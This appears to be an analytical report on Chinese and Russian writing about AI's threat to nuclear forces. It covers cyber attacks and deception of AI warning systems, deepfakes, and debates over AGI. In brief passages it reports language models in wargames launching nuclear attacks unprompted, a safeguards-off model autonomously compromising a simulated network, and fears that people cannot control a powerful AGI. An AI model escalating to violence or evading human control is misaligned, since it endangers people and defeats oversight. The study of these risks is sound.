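| AI helps both sides | 99% | 90% | 17% |
| AI helps only the attacker | 90% | 90% | 85% |

The numbers are invented and treat the flaws as independent, but they show that better tools on both sides can leave the defender safer than before. The defender has an advantage because it owns the software and can search it before the enemy does. Nuclear forces may struggle to use this advantage, because they keep equipment for decades and have to test every change carefully. A military that uses AI to find a flaw but takes five years to repair it is closer to the last row of the table than to the middle one.

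Isolation also protects NC3. Attackers abroad cannot directly reach a network that has no connection to the internet, however good their software is. They need another way in, such as an insider, a maintenance device or a compromised supplier. The Bush administration's attempt on North Korea's supply chain shows that governments look for such routes, but using them takes spies and years of preparation, which AI speeds up much less. Secrecy makes an attack harder still, because an AI program cannot search code that it has never obtained.

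According to Ding and Jiang's review of earlier research, many scholars see a more general reason for calm. They think that cyber weapons and other new weapons have limited disruptive power and cannot match the political and psychological effect of nuclear weapons. To support this judgement, the review cites a 2009 RAND study, which predates modern AI. The comparison also overlooks that a cyber attack doesn't have to be as destructive as a nuclear weapon to stop one from being launched.

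### Deceiving the system from outside

Isolating computers from outside networks gives little protection against deception. A warning radar has to accept signals from outside, and an intelligence service has to collect information that its enemies may have planted. An attacker can supply false signals or information without breaking into any computer.

Ding and Jiang also warn that disrupted communications and misleading sensor data could cause an AI system to start an unnecessary nuclear attack. They are writing about US reliance on AI, but the danger would be the same in a Chinese system. Xu Lin and his co-authors described in *PLA Daily* how an enemy could trick an AI system by exposing or hiding the information it relies on. Jamestown calls this data poisoning. Strictly, that term means corrupting the examples from which a system learns, but this trick also works on a system that is already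 trained. For example, an enemy might repeat the same noisy exercise for years until the software treats real preparations for war as routine.

Because real nuclear crises are rare, the designers of a warning system would have to train it on simulations and on data from tests and exercises. An enemy who can guess what these contain is more likely to find a case the system will get wrong.

Deepfakes, realistic false recordings made with AI, deceive people rather than sensors. Chinese experts describe a scenario in which someone fakes a video or audio recording of senior civilian or military leaders and leaks it to another country's intelligence service. The service might mistake it for a real secret recording and report that an attack is coming. The recording would be hard to verify, because asking the leaders' government about it could reveal how the service obtained it.

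The person making the final decision may not catch the error. The United States has promised to keep humans involved in nuclear decisions, but Ding and Jiang think commanders may still trust the machine too much, because people tolerate betrayal by a machine better than betrayal by another person, and often assume that a new system has kept the old one's safety checks. Their example is Lavender, an Israeli program that helped select bombing targets in Gaza, whose operators said they did little more than approve its choices. The case shows that human approval can become a formality even when the rules require it. However, Lavender's operators were handling many routine decisions, while a nuclear launch would be a single decision that every participant knew to be momentous.

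Leaders may also trust the system too little. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cyber governance whom Saalman cites, argues that the opacity of AI in facilities such as nuclear control systems could make people doubt its decisions in an emergency. After an attacker has discredited the system with several false alarms, its operators might ignore a real one.

Other Chinese scholars think that AI would make warning systems safer. A 2021 article in the Chinese *Journal of Intelligence* proposed using it to sort data and separate real warnings from false ones, which would give leaders more time. Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that more reliable warning would reduce misjudgement. Both benefits are plausible when errors come from faulty equipment or overloaded staff, but less certain when an enemy studies the software and designs false signals for it. Yuan writes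 that Chinese analysts fear cyber manipulation of AI in command systems could lead to pre-emptive nuclear use.

Huang notes that during the Cold War, people avoided disaster after false warnings by rechecking them and contacting the other side by hotline. He thinks that hypersonic missiles could leave almost no time for this, and that governments may feel pressure to hand the launch decision to a machine.

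### Russia's command links

Russia's most authoritative statement on attacks against command systems is in its nuclear policy, which lists attacks that would disrupt a nuclear response among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. This condition does not specify the means of attack, so a cyber attack that cut off launch orders could meet it. Russian officers also include jamming of warning radars and command posts in their scenario of a massed aerospace attack. These sources show that Moscow fears losing control of its nuclear forces, but they do not give AI as a reason for that fear.

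Soviet planners had already prepared for a loss of communications. Huang mentions their idea of a computer that would retaliate automatically if it could not contact the country's leaders after a first strike, and says that neither superpower had adopted such a system by the end of the Cold War. But the Soviet Union deployed a partly automatic system, Perimeter, in the 1980s. Its rockets could broadcast launch orders if ordinary links had failed, but officers in a bunker kept the final decision. By most accounts it also monitored for signs of nuclear explosions, so a cyber attack that only cut communications with Moscow should not have triggered it. Such a system makes an attack on communications less useful, but it also adds sensors that an enemy could try to deceive.

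### The cyber advances of 2026

AI systems have become much better at breaking into networks since the Chinese analysts wrote in 2021. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that these two OpenAI models compromised a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The models ran with their safeguards off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

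The result supports the 2021 claim that AI would find and exploit flaws quickly. It is weaker evidence about whether an attacker could enter an isolated military network that runs secret software and is monitored by defenders.

Chinese civilian experts had already written about newer AI systems earlier in the year. In March 2026 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published a report on the misuse of advanced AI by non-state groups. Lu Chuanying wrote the opening chapter. The report grew out of meetings in Munich with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. Its focus on terrorists and criminal gangs overlaps with Huang's fear that a third party could provoke a nuclear crisis. In June, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences* that AI-driven attacks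 were changing rapidly and becoming harder to detect, and examined how AI could help protect critical infrastructure.

Both works cover much more than nuclear forces. They show that Chinese experts take the new capabilities seriously, but they don't establish whether Chinese or Russian officers now link these models to an attack on nuclear command.

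## How urgent Chinese and Russian writers think the danger is

Chinese and Russian writers rarely say how urgent they think the threat from AI is. Five signs help readers judge it: the dates the writers give, whether they write that AI "may" weaken nuclear retaliation or that it does, where AI ranks among the threats they describe, how senior the author and the outlet are, and whether they ask for action now. Detail alone doesn't show urgency, since a writer can describe at length a danger they believe is decades away.

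All five can mislead. A government may have to act long before a danger is expected to arrive, because a response can take years. Many of the silos that China began building in 2020 may still be empty six years later. If a full response to a new threat takes ten years, a government must decide by 2030 to be ready for a danger that arrives in 2040.

Writers use "may" partly out of academic habit, but the word makes a large difference when an argument has several steps. Suppose an author writes that AI may find China's launchers, that finding them may tempt Washington to strike, and that the strike may succeed. If each step has a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of a successful strike is one in eight.

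An article about AI focuses on AI, so only general surveys of threats can fairly show how it ranks against other dangers. Chinese policy articles also tend to end with recommendations, so a closing request to pay close attention to American technology is weak evidence of urgency. A demand for a particular weapon by a particular year would be much stronger evidence.

### Two early Chinese assessments

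In August 2018 Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng wrote a report for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) on why people worry about AI and international security. The centre's English notice of the report, Tsinghua CISS's *Uncertainties* (2020), begins with the view that AI was still "weak AI", able to do only one task. Chen and Zhu nevertheless thought it could threaten nuclear deterrence.

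Saalman sets out both sides of the argument. On the alarmed side, AI is dangerous even if it only makes retaliation less credible. Chen and Zhu write that AI's value for reconnaissance has increased Chinese and Russian fears that the United States will track and target mobile launchers. If uncrewed weapons can also hide and get through defences, an attack becomes less risky and more effective. Leaders then feel more pressure to strike first, or they build more dangerous weapons to make up for the lost deterrence and rush unsafe AI into service. Governments end up having to choose between attacking too early and losing the war.

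Chen and Zhu think better reconnaissance can give leaders more reliable information when nuclear powers distrust each other. AI could also help inspectors verify disarmament. They call the instability AI causes "not completely unsolvable" in technical terms, because a country can strengthen its silos so that enough missiles survive a first strike.

This remedy does not match the problem they describe. Stronger silos do not protect mobile launchers on the road, and CSIS has since estimated that no Chinese silo would currently survive an accurate US nuclear strike. Better reconnaissance also carries a risk, because satellites good enough to show that no attack is coming may be good enough to find launchers. Chen and Zhu treat the fear as already real, but in Saalman's account they do not date the danger or estimate how many launchers the United States could find.

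A year later, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai called AI's effect on strategic stability "conditional" in *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence* (2019). She thinks AI can affect stability because power is shifting between states, governments put too much faith in technology, and stability now depends on much more than nuclear weapons. She argues that governments often panic about being overtaken and pay little attention to whether the technology works. On that view, fear of AI can damage stability even if AI cannot find any launchers.

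Cai also lists the nuclear uses of AI and judges their effects to be mixed. AI in early warning could make a mistaken launch less likely, while AI in missile defence would lower confidence that a second strike could get through. AI in surveillance would raise fear of a decapitating strike but could also build trust by making forces more transparent. She took this list largely from presentations by a Japanese and a Russian expert at a workshop in Beijing in September 2018, so it is not a purely Chinese assessment.

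Her most alarming passage concerns software that recognises targets automatically and combines data from many sensors. She writes that this "may seriously weaken nuclear force survivability" and would affect China and Russia more because they rely mainly on mobile ICBMs, but she adds that such systems remain "extremely difficult" to develop. Her point about mobile ICBMs suited China better than Russia, which has slightly more missile tubes on its submarines than road-mobile ICBM launchers. Her remark about difficulty is more out of date than the rest of the essay, because software now recognises objects far better than it did in 2019. The obstacles Li Bin identified, such as trees and buildings that block the radar, have changed much less.

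Cai gives one date, citing a report that AI could upset the nuclear balance and make current means of deterrence fail by 2040. The date comes from a 2018 RAND study by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, based on workshops held in 2017. A Chinese scholar repeating an American date is weak evidence of when Chinese officials expect trouble.

Huang Zhong, the lecturer who wrote about cyber attacks on nuclear systems, takes a more alarmed view in an article that cites the same RAND study. Jia and Wang, who deny that AI threatens nuclear forces, also drew on a 2018 RAND study. These Chinese authors reached very different levels of alarm from much the same American material, so their disagreement is weak evidence of what anyone in China knows about US capabilities.

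### How firmly Chinese authors put it

Even Ding and Jiang, whose article is among the most alarmed, hedge their claims. They write that US military AI "may" pose a severe challenge to strategic stability and "may" set off an arms race. They go slightly further on pre-emptive nuclear strikes, which they say such AI is liable to provoke. The title of Luo Yi's 2019 article in the Chinese magazine *World Affairs* also warned that AI "may" increase the risk of nuclear war.

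Liu and Li write that AI "will" weaken nuclear deterrence because it is hard to trace and spreads easily. These reasons have little to do with finding missiles. Their advice is mild, as they want China to follow the technology and US strategy closely and to prepare a response.

Huang uses the firmest wording about nuclear forces. In 2020 he wrote that modern technology, especially intelligent weapons, "is eroding" the ability of strategic nuclear weapons to survive a first strike. He explained that AI can use satellites, drones and radar to find hidden weapons much faster than people can, and can guide more precise strikes, making a country much more likely to lose its ability to retaliate on a large scale. He expected the country leading in AI to threaten nuclear use more readily to win concessions.

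Huang qualifies this in the same article, noting that the use of AI in nuclear war had not gone beyond theory, experiments and early deployment. A year earlier, in *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations in the Next Ten Years* (2019), he had written that AI could not yet fundamentally change the world's military balance, though it would start a new arms race. The two articles can both be right if the erosion is slow, but a reader who saw only the later one would think him much more worried.

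Huang's 2020 article also ends with a list of dangers to China, including US financial power, uncrewed American ships and aircraft near China's coast, and attempts to spread democracy in China. The list does not include the loss of China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. He may have considered this less pressing than the other dangers, or thought it unwise to discuss Chinese nuclear weaknesses in print.

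Sceptics use the most confident wording. Jia and Wang write that AI "does not affect" stability based on nuclear deterrence. But neither Huang nor Jia and Wang had data on how often US sensors find Chinese launchers, so confident wording is a poor guide to how strong the evidence is.

### From general essays to American programmes

The early essays treat AI as a broad historical force. Huang, for example, compares intelligent weapons to electricity. Later authors looked more closely at what the United States was buying and building. Zhu Rongsheng moved partly in this direction three years after his report with Chen. His *The Challenges of AI Militarisation and US-China Cooperation* (2021) cited the Pentagon's spending on AI, which had grown from about $600 million in the 2016 financial year to $927 million in 2020 and supported more than 600 projects. The paper still focused on how the two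 countries could manage the risk together.

In 2024 Liu and Li examined the organisation, budgets, staffing and alliances behind US military AI. In 2025 Ding and Jiang wrote about specific programmes, including Project Maven and the Global Information Dominance Experiment. Their article came out of a research project on AI in US nuclear weapons that Shanghai's social science planning body approved in 2023. The local grant shows that a public body thought this subject worth funding, but not that China's leaders are worried.

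Yang Nan's *The US Artificial Intelligence Armament Posture and Its Assessment* appeared later in 2025 in *Contemporary International Relations*. The journal belongs to a Beijing think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Yuan cites the article as an example of how closely Chinese analysts follow other powers' use of AI in military and nuclear systems, but does not report how urgent Yang thinks the danger is.

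Articles on named US programmes suggest that Chinese scholars now take the subject more seriously as a practical matter, but they do not prove greater alarm. They may also reflect worsening relations between China and the United States, and the fact that Washington published more about its military AI in these years, which gave foreign scholars more to study. Ding and Jiang know far more about US programmes than Chen and Zhu did in 2018, but they still hedge their claims with "may" and give no estimate of how many Chinese missiles would survive.

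Other Chinese scholars continued to write calmly about AI in 2025. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *Beyond the Nuclear Analogy Trap*, warn against comparing AI to nuclear weapons. They think the comparison exaggerates the similarities between the two technologies, and that Cold War thinking reduces a problem with many participants to a contest between two. In the same journal issue, Qi Haotian (2025), in *Beyond Dualism*, sorts international dealings over AI by the size of the risk and how easily governments can recognise it. Nuclear risk is one of his five examples, alongside military modernisation, green industry, competition in language models, and computing's energy use.

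Qi's second question, whether governments can recognise the risk, is relevant to the nuclear case because satellite images can show a new silo field but not better software for finding launchers. Qi argues that rivals who judge a risk differently will also differ in how willing they are to cooperate and what precautions they take. This could explain why Chinese authors might call for talks even if they think the danger is uncertain, since visible proof could come too late.

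Outside summaries of Chinese opinion disagree. In *Strategic Stability and Emerging Russian and Chinese Technologies*, a paper from research centres in California, Krause, Peh and Warren report that many Chinese commentators seem to expect AI to erode strategic stability. They add that recent studies of Chinese publications find fear within the establishment that China could lose its second-strike capability.

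In a May 2026 brief, Yuan finds "general confidence" among Chinese experts that strategic stability can last, because nuclear forces currently use AI only in tentative and limited ways and nuclear powers protect their weapons through hardening, concealment and redundancy. Yuan also co-wrote the 2023 survey of Chinese thinking, which used the same three terms, so his later judgement may rest partly on older texts. He also describes AI-enabled surveillance in the 2026 brief as a serious threat to China's second strike.

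These findings conflict less than they seem to. A Chinese expert can believe both that AI will make deterrence harder and that China can keep up by building more launchers and hiding them better. On this view, the danger is serious but is developing slowly enough for China to respond. This seems to be the most common position in the Chinese articles, though nobody has checked that against a representative sample.

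### Official Chinese statements

In November 2025 China's government published a white paper on arms control, its most authoritative recent statement on nuclear weapons. Saalman quotes separate passages from it on survivability and AI. The government wants a "lean and effective" nuclear force that can survive, give early warning, get through missile defences and respond quickly. On AI, it wants people to keep final responsibility and all "relevant weapon systems" to remain under human control. Saalman does not report any statement in the paper that AI threatens the survivability of China's nuclear forces.

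This official wording is mostly about accidents and unauthorised actions. It is less specific than the November 2024 agreement between President Xi and President Biden, which affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The white paper returned to a broader phrase, "relevant weapon systems", which China had used in 2021. If Chinese leaders had become much more worried about AI and nuclear weapons in the year after the agreement, one might expect more specific language, but a government that wants to keep its options open also has a reason to be vague.

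China's delegation told a United Nations committee in October 2025 that military AI poses "huge risks". In the statement, which Yuan reproduces, the delegation wanted to prevent indiscriminate killing and the malicious use of AI weapons but did not mention nuclear retaliation. According to Yuan, Beijing has also promoted agreements between countries not to use AI-enabled weapons against each other's strategic assets. That comes closest to official recognition of the danger, since nuclear forces are a country's most important strategic assets.

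Beijing is also willing to talk. American and Chinese officials held their first government meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The two presidents agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). In the Chinese edition, Sun Chenghao calls the 2024 agreement on human control an important "red line" for military AI. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, says AI safety is one of the few areas where the two countries still have room for constructive contact. Both write as though governments can manage the risk by negotiation, but people who organise such meetings have good reason to stress what the meetings can achieve.

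Chinese authors who ask for more than talks seldom set a deadline. Ding and Jiang want China to make a major effort to improve its own military AI, and to promote international rules. The PLA's target dates of 2027 and 2035 are for its own modernisation and do not show when it expects American AI to endanger its missiles.

### Russia's two main worries

CNA (2025) studied Russian military writing and concluded in September of that year that Russian military leaders remain "chiefly preoccupied" with two long-standing US programmes, Prompt Global Strike and ballistic missile defence, the latter most recently in the form of Golden Dome. Russian strategists fear that Prompt Global Strike, as part of a massed aerospace attack, could disable their nuclear forces before Moscow has used them.

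CNA's summary also ranks some lesser worries. Threats in space are significant, particularly since Western commercial satellite firms began helping Ukraine. Possible US deployments in Finland and Sweden have added to older fears, and the spread of US strike weapons in eastern Europe is a secondary concern. The summary does not mention AI. This is better evidence of how AI ranks than any article on AI could give, because CNA was looking at threats in general. It does not prove that AI plays no part in these worries, since better software could be part of the strike weapons and satellites that Russian officers mention.

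American participants in a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory concluded that Russia and China appear to think they are still vulnerable to a US nuclear first strike, despite more than a decade of modernisation (Center for Global Security Research, 2026). The workshop summary links that modernisation to better US precision strike and missile defence. Beijing and Moscow can therefore see an urgent threat to their nuclear forces without regarding AI as its main cause.

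In Russia, too, a senior officer, Major General Sterlin, did not include AI among the main threats he listed in 2019, at least in Massicot's summary. CEPA, a research organisation in Washington, traces Russia's nuclear doctrine to the defence ministry and probably to units under the General Staff. It notes that Sterlin commented on the doctrine in the ministry's newspaper in August 2020 and later became a three-star general.

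President Putin has spoken about AI in far more dramatic terms. Danilov, Danilova and Dubrovskiy (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of the United States and China's Experience*, quote his 2019 remark that whoever gains a monopoly in AI will become the ruler of the world. He was speaking about power in general, and did not address whether American software could find Russian missiles.

### Burenok and the Russian AI literature

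Vasily Burenok's April 2021 article in *Military Thought* is the most authoritative Russian military text on AI with a detailed English account. Burenok is a reserve major general who used to head the defence ministry's 46th research institute, which studies what weapons Russia should develop and buy. According to Anya Fink's review for the NATO Defense College, he believes AI can radically change armed combat and the whole contest for power between states.

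He is much more cautious about the AI that exists today. He complains that Russian journalists and military writers call almost any automated system AI, when the term should mean a computer that can decide with incomplete information and learn to handle situations its designers did not foresee. He expects useful systems to remain narrow, because building one that can do everything a person does would cost too much. He also thinks AI will be easier to use in weapons than in commanding forces, since no two situations in war are the same.

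Burenok lists nine military uses of AI, from reconnaissance and cyber attack to supplying spare parts, none of them specifically nuclear. He says the world's priorities include software that identifies targets, control of robot swarms, small satellites run by AI, and programs that assign targets to weapons. An attacker would want all of these for hunting mobile launchers, but Fink does not report Burenok making that connection. Burenok expects swarms able to destroy enemy equipment in the "not-so-distant future", which is the closest he comes to giving a date.

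Burenok also names five problems that designers in Russia and elsewhere still have to solve, including modelling how people reason in combat, enabling a machine to understand spoken orders in an emergency, and keeping it up to date while it works. Fink calls these challenges daunting and expects them to take a long time. Burenok discusses US programmes, but by Fink's account he does not compare them with Russia's or call for "mirror measures", the common Russian term for matching a rival's actions. He closes by warning that letting machines plan and change their own behaviour is a very risky path for humanity.

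Colonel General Zarudnitsky, an even more senior officer who heads the General Staff's academy, saw AI as an opportunity. He wrote in January 2021 that AI was helping to create new ways of using Russia's forces, including its strategic deterrent forces. Krause and colleagues also report that Russian leaders expect AI in early warning systems to make their arsenal less vulnerable. They add that Russia may use autonomous weapons to guard silos against saboteurs.

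Two recent Russian papers describe AI as improving existing weapons. Stefanovich's 2025 article, discussed earlier, says this about drones and long-range missiles. Danilov and colleagues, of RUDN University in Moscow, write in 2026 that most military AI further automates existing technology. They take the point from a 2023 work that Stefanovich co-wrote, so it is not a second independent opinion.

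Danilov and colleagues think no country yet uses AI in a way that counts as a military innovation, which, unlike a new technology alone, requires armed forces to change how they organise and fight. They illustrate the difference with aircraft carriers, which Britain treated as support for its battleships in the Second World War, while the United States and Japan grouped other warships around them. Yuan, by contrast, describes AI as already deeply integrated into military systems and points to the US and Israeli strikes that killed much of Iran's top leadership in the first hours of the 2026 war. Danilov and colleagues last consulted many of their online sources in August 2024, so their judgement may already have been out of date when it was published.

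They also treat the AI contest as one between the United States and China, and expect its outcome to affect the balance of power between the two. Their conclusions do not include a danger to Russia's nuclear forces. The omission is striking in a Russian journal, but this is a single article by civilian academics.

Russian authors thus mostly present AI as an aid to threats that already worried them. The massed aerospace attack they describe would be almost the same without AI. Many Chinese authors also describe old dangers, such as missile defence and the tracking of launchers, but they give AI a larger part in making these dangers worse and devote whole articles to it. Russia's larger arsenal and its ability to launch within minutes may explain some of the difference. The war in Ukraine may explain more, because it has given Russian officers more immediate problems.

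### The two countries compared

In the table, "firm" means good sources directly support the entry, "fair" means the evidence is incomplete or comes partly from shared sources, and "weak" means very few texts are available.

| Sign | China | How firm | Russia | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Rare; Cai's 2040 comes from RAND | Fair | No date for a threat to nuclear forces | Weak |
| "May" or "does" | Mostly "may"; Huang is more definite | Fair | Burenok is definite about AI's importance, but not about nuclear forces | Weak |
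| Rank among threats | Central in some academic articles, but not named as a nuclear threat in the 2025 white paper | Fair | Behind Prompt Global Strike and missile defence | Firm |
| Seniority | Mostly academics, with some military authors | Firm | Senior officers discuss AI mainly as a tool for Russia | Fair |
| Action now | Calls for Chinese military AI, rules and talks, usually without deadlines | Fair | Demands concern missile defence and precision strike more than AI | Fair |

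## What they say about artificial general intelligence

Today's targeting software gives China and Russia a reason to hide their missiles better or build more of them. It gives them little reason to attack American AI laboratories, because the US military would still have the software afterwards. A government has a reason to stop AI development only if it fears much stronger AI in the future. American discussion of this danger centres on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human performance across most tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed it.

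To interfere, a government that feared AGI would also have to expect it soon, expect the United States to reach it first, and doubt that it could catch up in time. If the United States reached AGI two years before China and then needed five years to turn it into new satellites, undersea sensors and interceptors, China would have its own AGI for the last three of those years and could use it to develop countermeasures. If AGI cut the five years to one, the American systems would be ready a year before China had AGI. A lead would probably matter soonest in cyber attack, which needs no new factories.

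In spring 2025 Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked a panel at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, why the American lead in AI had not already done more to destabilise relations with China. He said that if he were Xi Jinping and heard what the leading laboratories were predicting, he would find that lead nearly intolerable. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the panel largely left the question unanswered. One possible answer is that China's leaders do not believe the laboratories' predictions.

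### The *PLA Daily* article

At least two senior Chinese military academics have written seriously about AGI. On 21 January 2025, *PLA Daily* published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the College of Joint Operations at China's National Defense University. Hu held the rank of major general and was the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. Xi signed the order for one of Hu's military awards, and by 2020 Hu's audio course on the science of war had more than 33 million plays on the PLA's education platform. His standing gives the article more weight than most, but it is a signed opinion piece, and most of the questions in it go unanswered.

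Rong and Hu think AGI would differ from large AI models mainly because it would speed up science and technology as a whole. The common view is that large models only make existing weapons somewhat better. Rong and Hu do not apply their argument to nuclear forces, but it matters there because faster research could produce new kinds of sensors. Although China can build decoys to fool a program that looks for missile trucks, it cannot design them for sensors that have not been invented.

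They also expect AGI to make autonomous weapons so fast and numerous that attack becomes strong, defence becomes difficult, and the best defensive strategy becomes "striking first". Suppose two sides have 100 weapons each, and one fires 50 at the other's weapons. If each shot destroys half a weapon on average, the attacker is left with 50 against 75, which is worse than where it started. If each shot destroys one and a half, the attacker is left with 50 against 25. Once the average passes one, each side has a reason to fire first.

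Rong and Hu present this as a danger that makes war more likely, not as advice. They are describing combat with AGI weapons rather than an attack on AI development. Nuclear weapons also weaken the logic, because 25 surviving missiles can still destroy cities. They do not discuss whether AGI could find or destroy China's nuclear forces.

Some scholars hope AGI would instead make war less likely. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars start when governments misjudge each other's strength or will, so better predictions might prevent them. Rong and Hu accept that AGI would reduce such mistakes, but they think its unpredictable and opaque behaviour would create a new "artificial intelligence fog", and that accurate predictions could make leaders confident enough to take desperate gambles.

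### Doubts about an "ultimate deterrent"

Rong and Hu ask whether AGI could become the ultimate deterrent, so powerful that nobody can use it, like nuclear weapons under mutual assured destruction. They see several obstacles. Nobody has experience of AGI in war, so each side would struggle to judge the other's AGI and could easily overestimate it. Governments demonstrated their nuclear weapons in tests that others could detect, but AGI has no obvious equivalent.

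Rong and Hu also write that AGI deters much less if people keep the authority to fire, but that giving machines this authority makes human lives depend on something with no stake in them. Here too, a Chinese warning relies on second-hand American evidence. Rong and Hu mention wargames in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, even from a neutral position. They credit the study to Cornell University, but researchers at Stanford, Georgia Tech and other American institutions wrote it, and Cornell only hosted the website where they posted it.

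They also worry about their own side's AGI. They ask whether people could control a powerful AGI at all, and cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who has said he has never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one. They come closest to the fear of losing a second strike when they briefly remark that the weaker of two unequal sides may have no opportunity to act. They wonder whether wargaming simulations could settle such a war before it began, but they do not connect this with missiles or warheads.

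The article ends with two priorities for the coming period: learning to cooperate with AGI, and guarding against an adversary's AGI "surprise strike". The Chinese word (突袭) is a military term for a sudden attack, so Rong and Hu mean an enemy that uses AGI, not merely one that invents it first. They recommend close study and stronger oversight but propose no specific defence. They never name the United States or any of its AI laboratories.

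Ye Chaoyang sounds less urgent in an editor's afterword, writing that AI developers repeatedly believe they have covered 90 per cent of the distance and then find they may have barely covered 10 per cent. Ye also thinks nobody can halt technological development, which is hard to reconcile with any plan to halt it in another country.

### Little sign of a wider debate

The translator who posted the full article in English on the online forum LessWrong in 2026 found no follow-up to it. Chinese military writing moved on to practical matters, such as using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, buying equipment and connecting sensors to commanders.

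A RAND study provides similar evidence. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 journal articles and news pieces from January 2024 to July 2025. The Chinese authors mostly wanted AI to improve logistics and speed up "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. They wrote little about escalation or AI acting outside human control. The RAND centre that ran the study studies the geopolitics of AGI, so its researchers had good reason to report any military writing on AGI they found.

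But Wang and colleagues may have missed some articles on AGI and deterrence. Most of the 16 journals they searched are technical, such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, and unlikely to publish an essay on the subject. They do not cite Rong and Hu's article, even though it appeared in the PLA's main newspaper during the period they covered. They also cannot tell why the subject comes up so rarely. PLA researchers may not be interested in it, may write about it only in classified or internal journals, or may leave it to civilians.

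### A Chinese term with two meanings

The usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能. Its first two characters mean "general" or "for general use", so the term can refer to human-level AGI or to general-purpose AI, meaning any system that can do more than one kind of job, such as a chatbot that also reads images. An official plan to promote 通用人工智能 may therefore be about putting today's models into factories. Rong and Hu avoid the ambiguity by giving the Chinese term once and then using the English letters "AGI".

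William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University think others make too much of the difference between the Chinese and English terms for artificial general intelligence. They told Mercy Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that authors use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. The AI researcher Pei Wang originally proposed the Chinese term for the same concept.

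This is good evidence about scientists, but officials can borrow a scientific term and use it more loosely. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) gives the example of a 2023 meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group. The official summary used 通用人工智能, and a later article in *People's Daily*, the Party newspaper, explained it as the opposite of "specialised" AI, which can do only one task. But the explanation is less clear than Chan suggests, because the article also called it "strong AI" and described a system that reasons from one case to another as people do.

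The surrounding words are usually the best clue. The table applies this test to Rong and Hu's article and to texts discussed by Chan and by Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*.

| Text | Surrounding words | Likelier meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rong and Hu, January 2025 | English letters; may one day surpass humans | AGI |
| *People's Daily*, 2023 | Opposite of specialised AI, but also "strong AI" | Unclear |
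| Beijing city government measures, 2023 | Computing, data and applications, but also new routes through brain-inspired systems | Mixed |
| Industry ministry meeting, June 2025 | "General" models listed beside models for particular industries | General-purpose AI |
| Alibaba's chief executive, September 2025 | Human-level ability, followed by self-improving superintelligence | AGI |

### Whether Beijing is pursuing AGI

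Matthew Johnson, of the Jamestown Foundation, argues that AGI has become a top-priority project for the Chinese Communist Party. He points to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which national ministries and the Beijing city government helped set up in 2020, and to a Shanghai programme of April 2025 that divides AGI into subfields such as brain-inspired intelligence. That month, Xi told the Politburo to seize the initiative in AI. In August the government published its "AI+" plan, with goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson sees spreading AI through the economy and pursuing AGI as two parts of one strategy.

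Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution in Washington, interprets much of the same evidence differently. China's 2017 AI plan uses the term AGI once, in passing, the AI+ plan does not refer directly to it, and Xi did not mention it to the Politburo. The AI+ plan's numerical targets are for adoption, 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Johnson treats a 2018 speech by Xi as a blueprint for AGI but acknowledges that the speech did not use the term.

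Johnson is right that the Chinese state pays for research aimed at AGI. Hannas, Chang and Chou found in *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) that leading state-funded institutes were also exploring routes to AGI other than large models, including AI that learns through a physical body. But a government can fund such institutes without believing that AGI is close or that it must reach AGI first. Most of Johnson's other evidence fits general-purpose AI at least as well as it fits AGI.

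Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, also sees little sign of a national race. In September 2025 he and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. They found no sign of a huge state project like the Manhattan Project. Ó hÉigeartaigh had acknowledged in an earlier paper that he could not see into China's defence sector, a serious limitation on a military question. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an imagined "Believer" and "Skeptic" argue over whether China is racing. ChinaTalk sided with the Skeptic because there was no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon.

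Chan's three tests of whether a government is sprinting towards AGI are whether it imports as many advanced American chips as it can, takes control of private data centres, and keeps its best models secret. In February 2026 Beijing was limiting chip imports to protect its own industry, had left the data centres with companies such as Alibaba, and was promoting models that anyone can download. The evidence on secrecy has since become less clear. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, mentions press reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced models, although Chinese laboratories said they had felt no pressure to stop releasing them openly.

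Chinese companies are much more open about wanting AGI. DeepSeek's founder has called it "our destination", and Alibaba's chief executive regards its arrival as certain. But these companies have far less computing power than their American rivals. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that US laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much.

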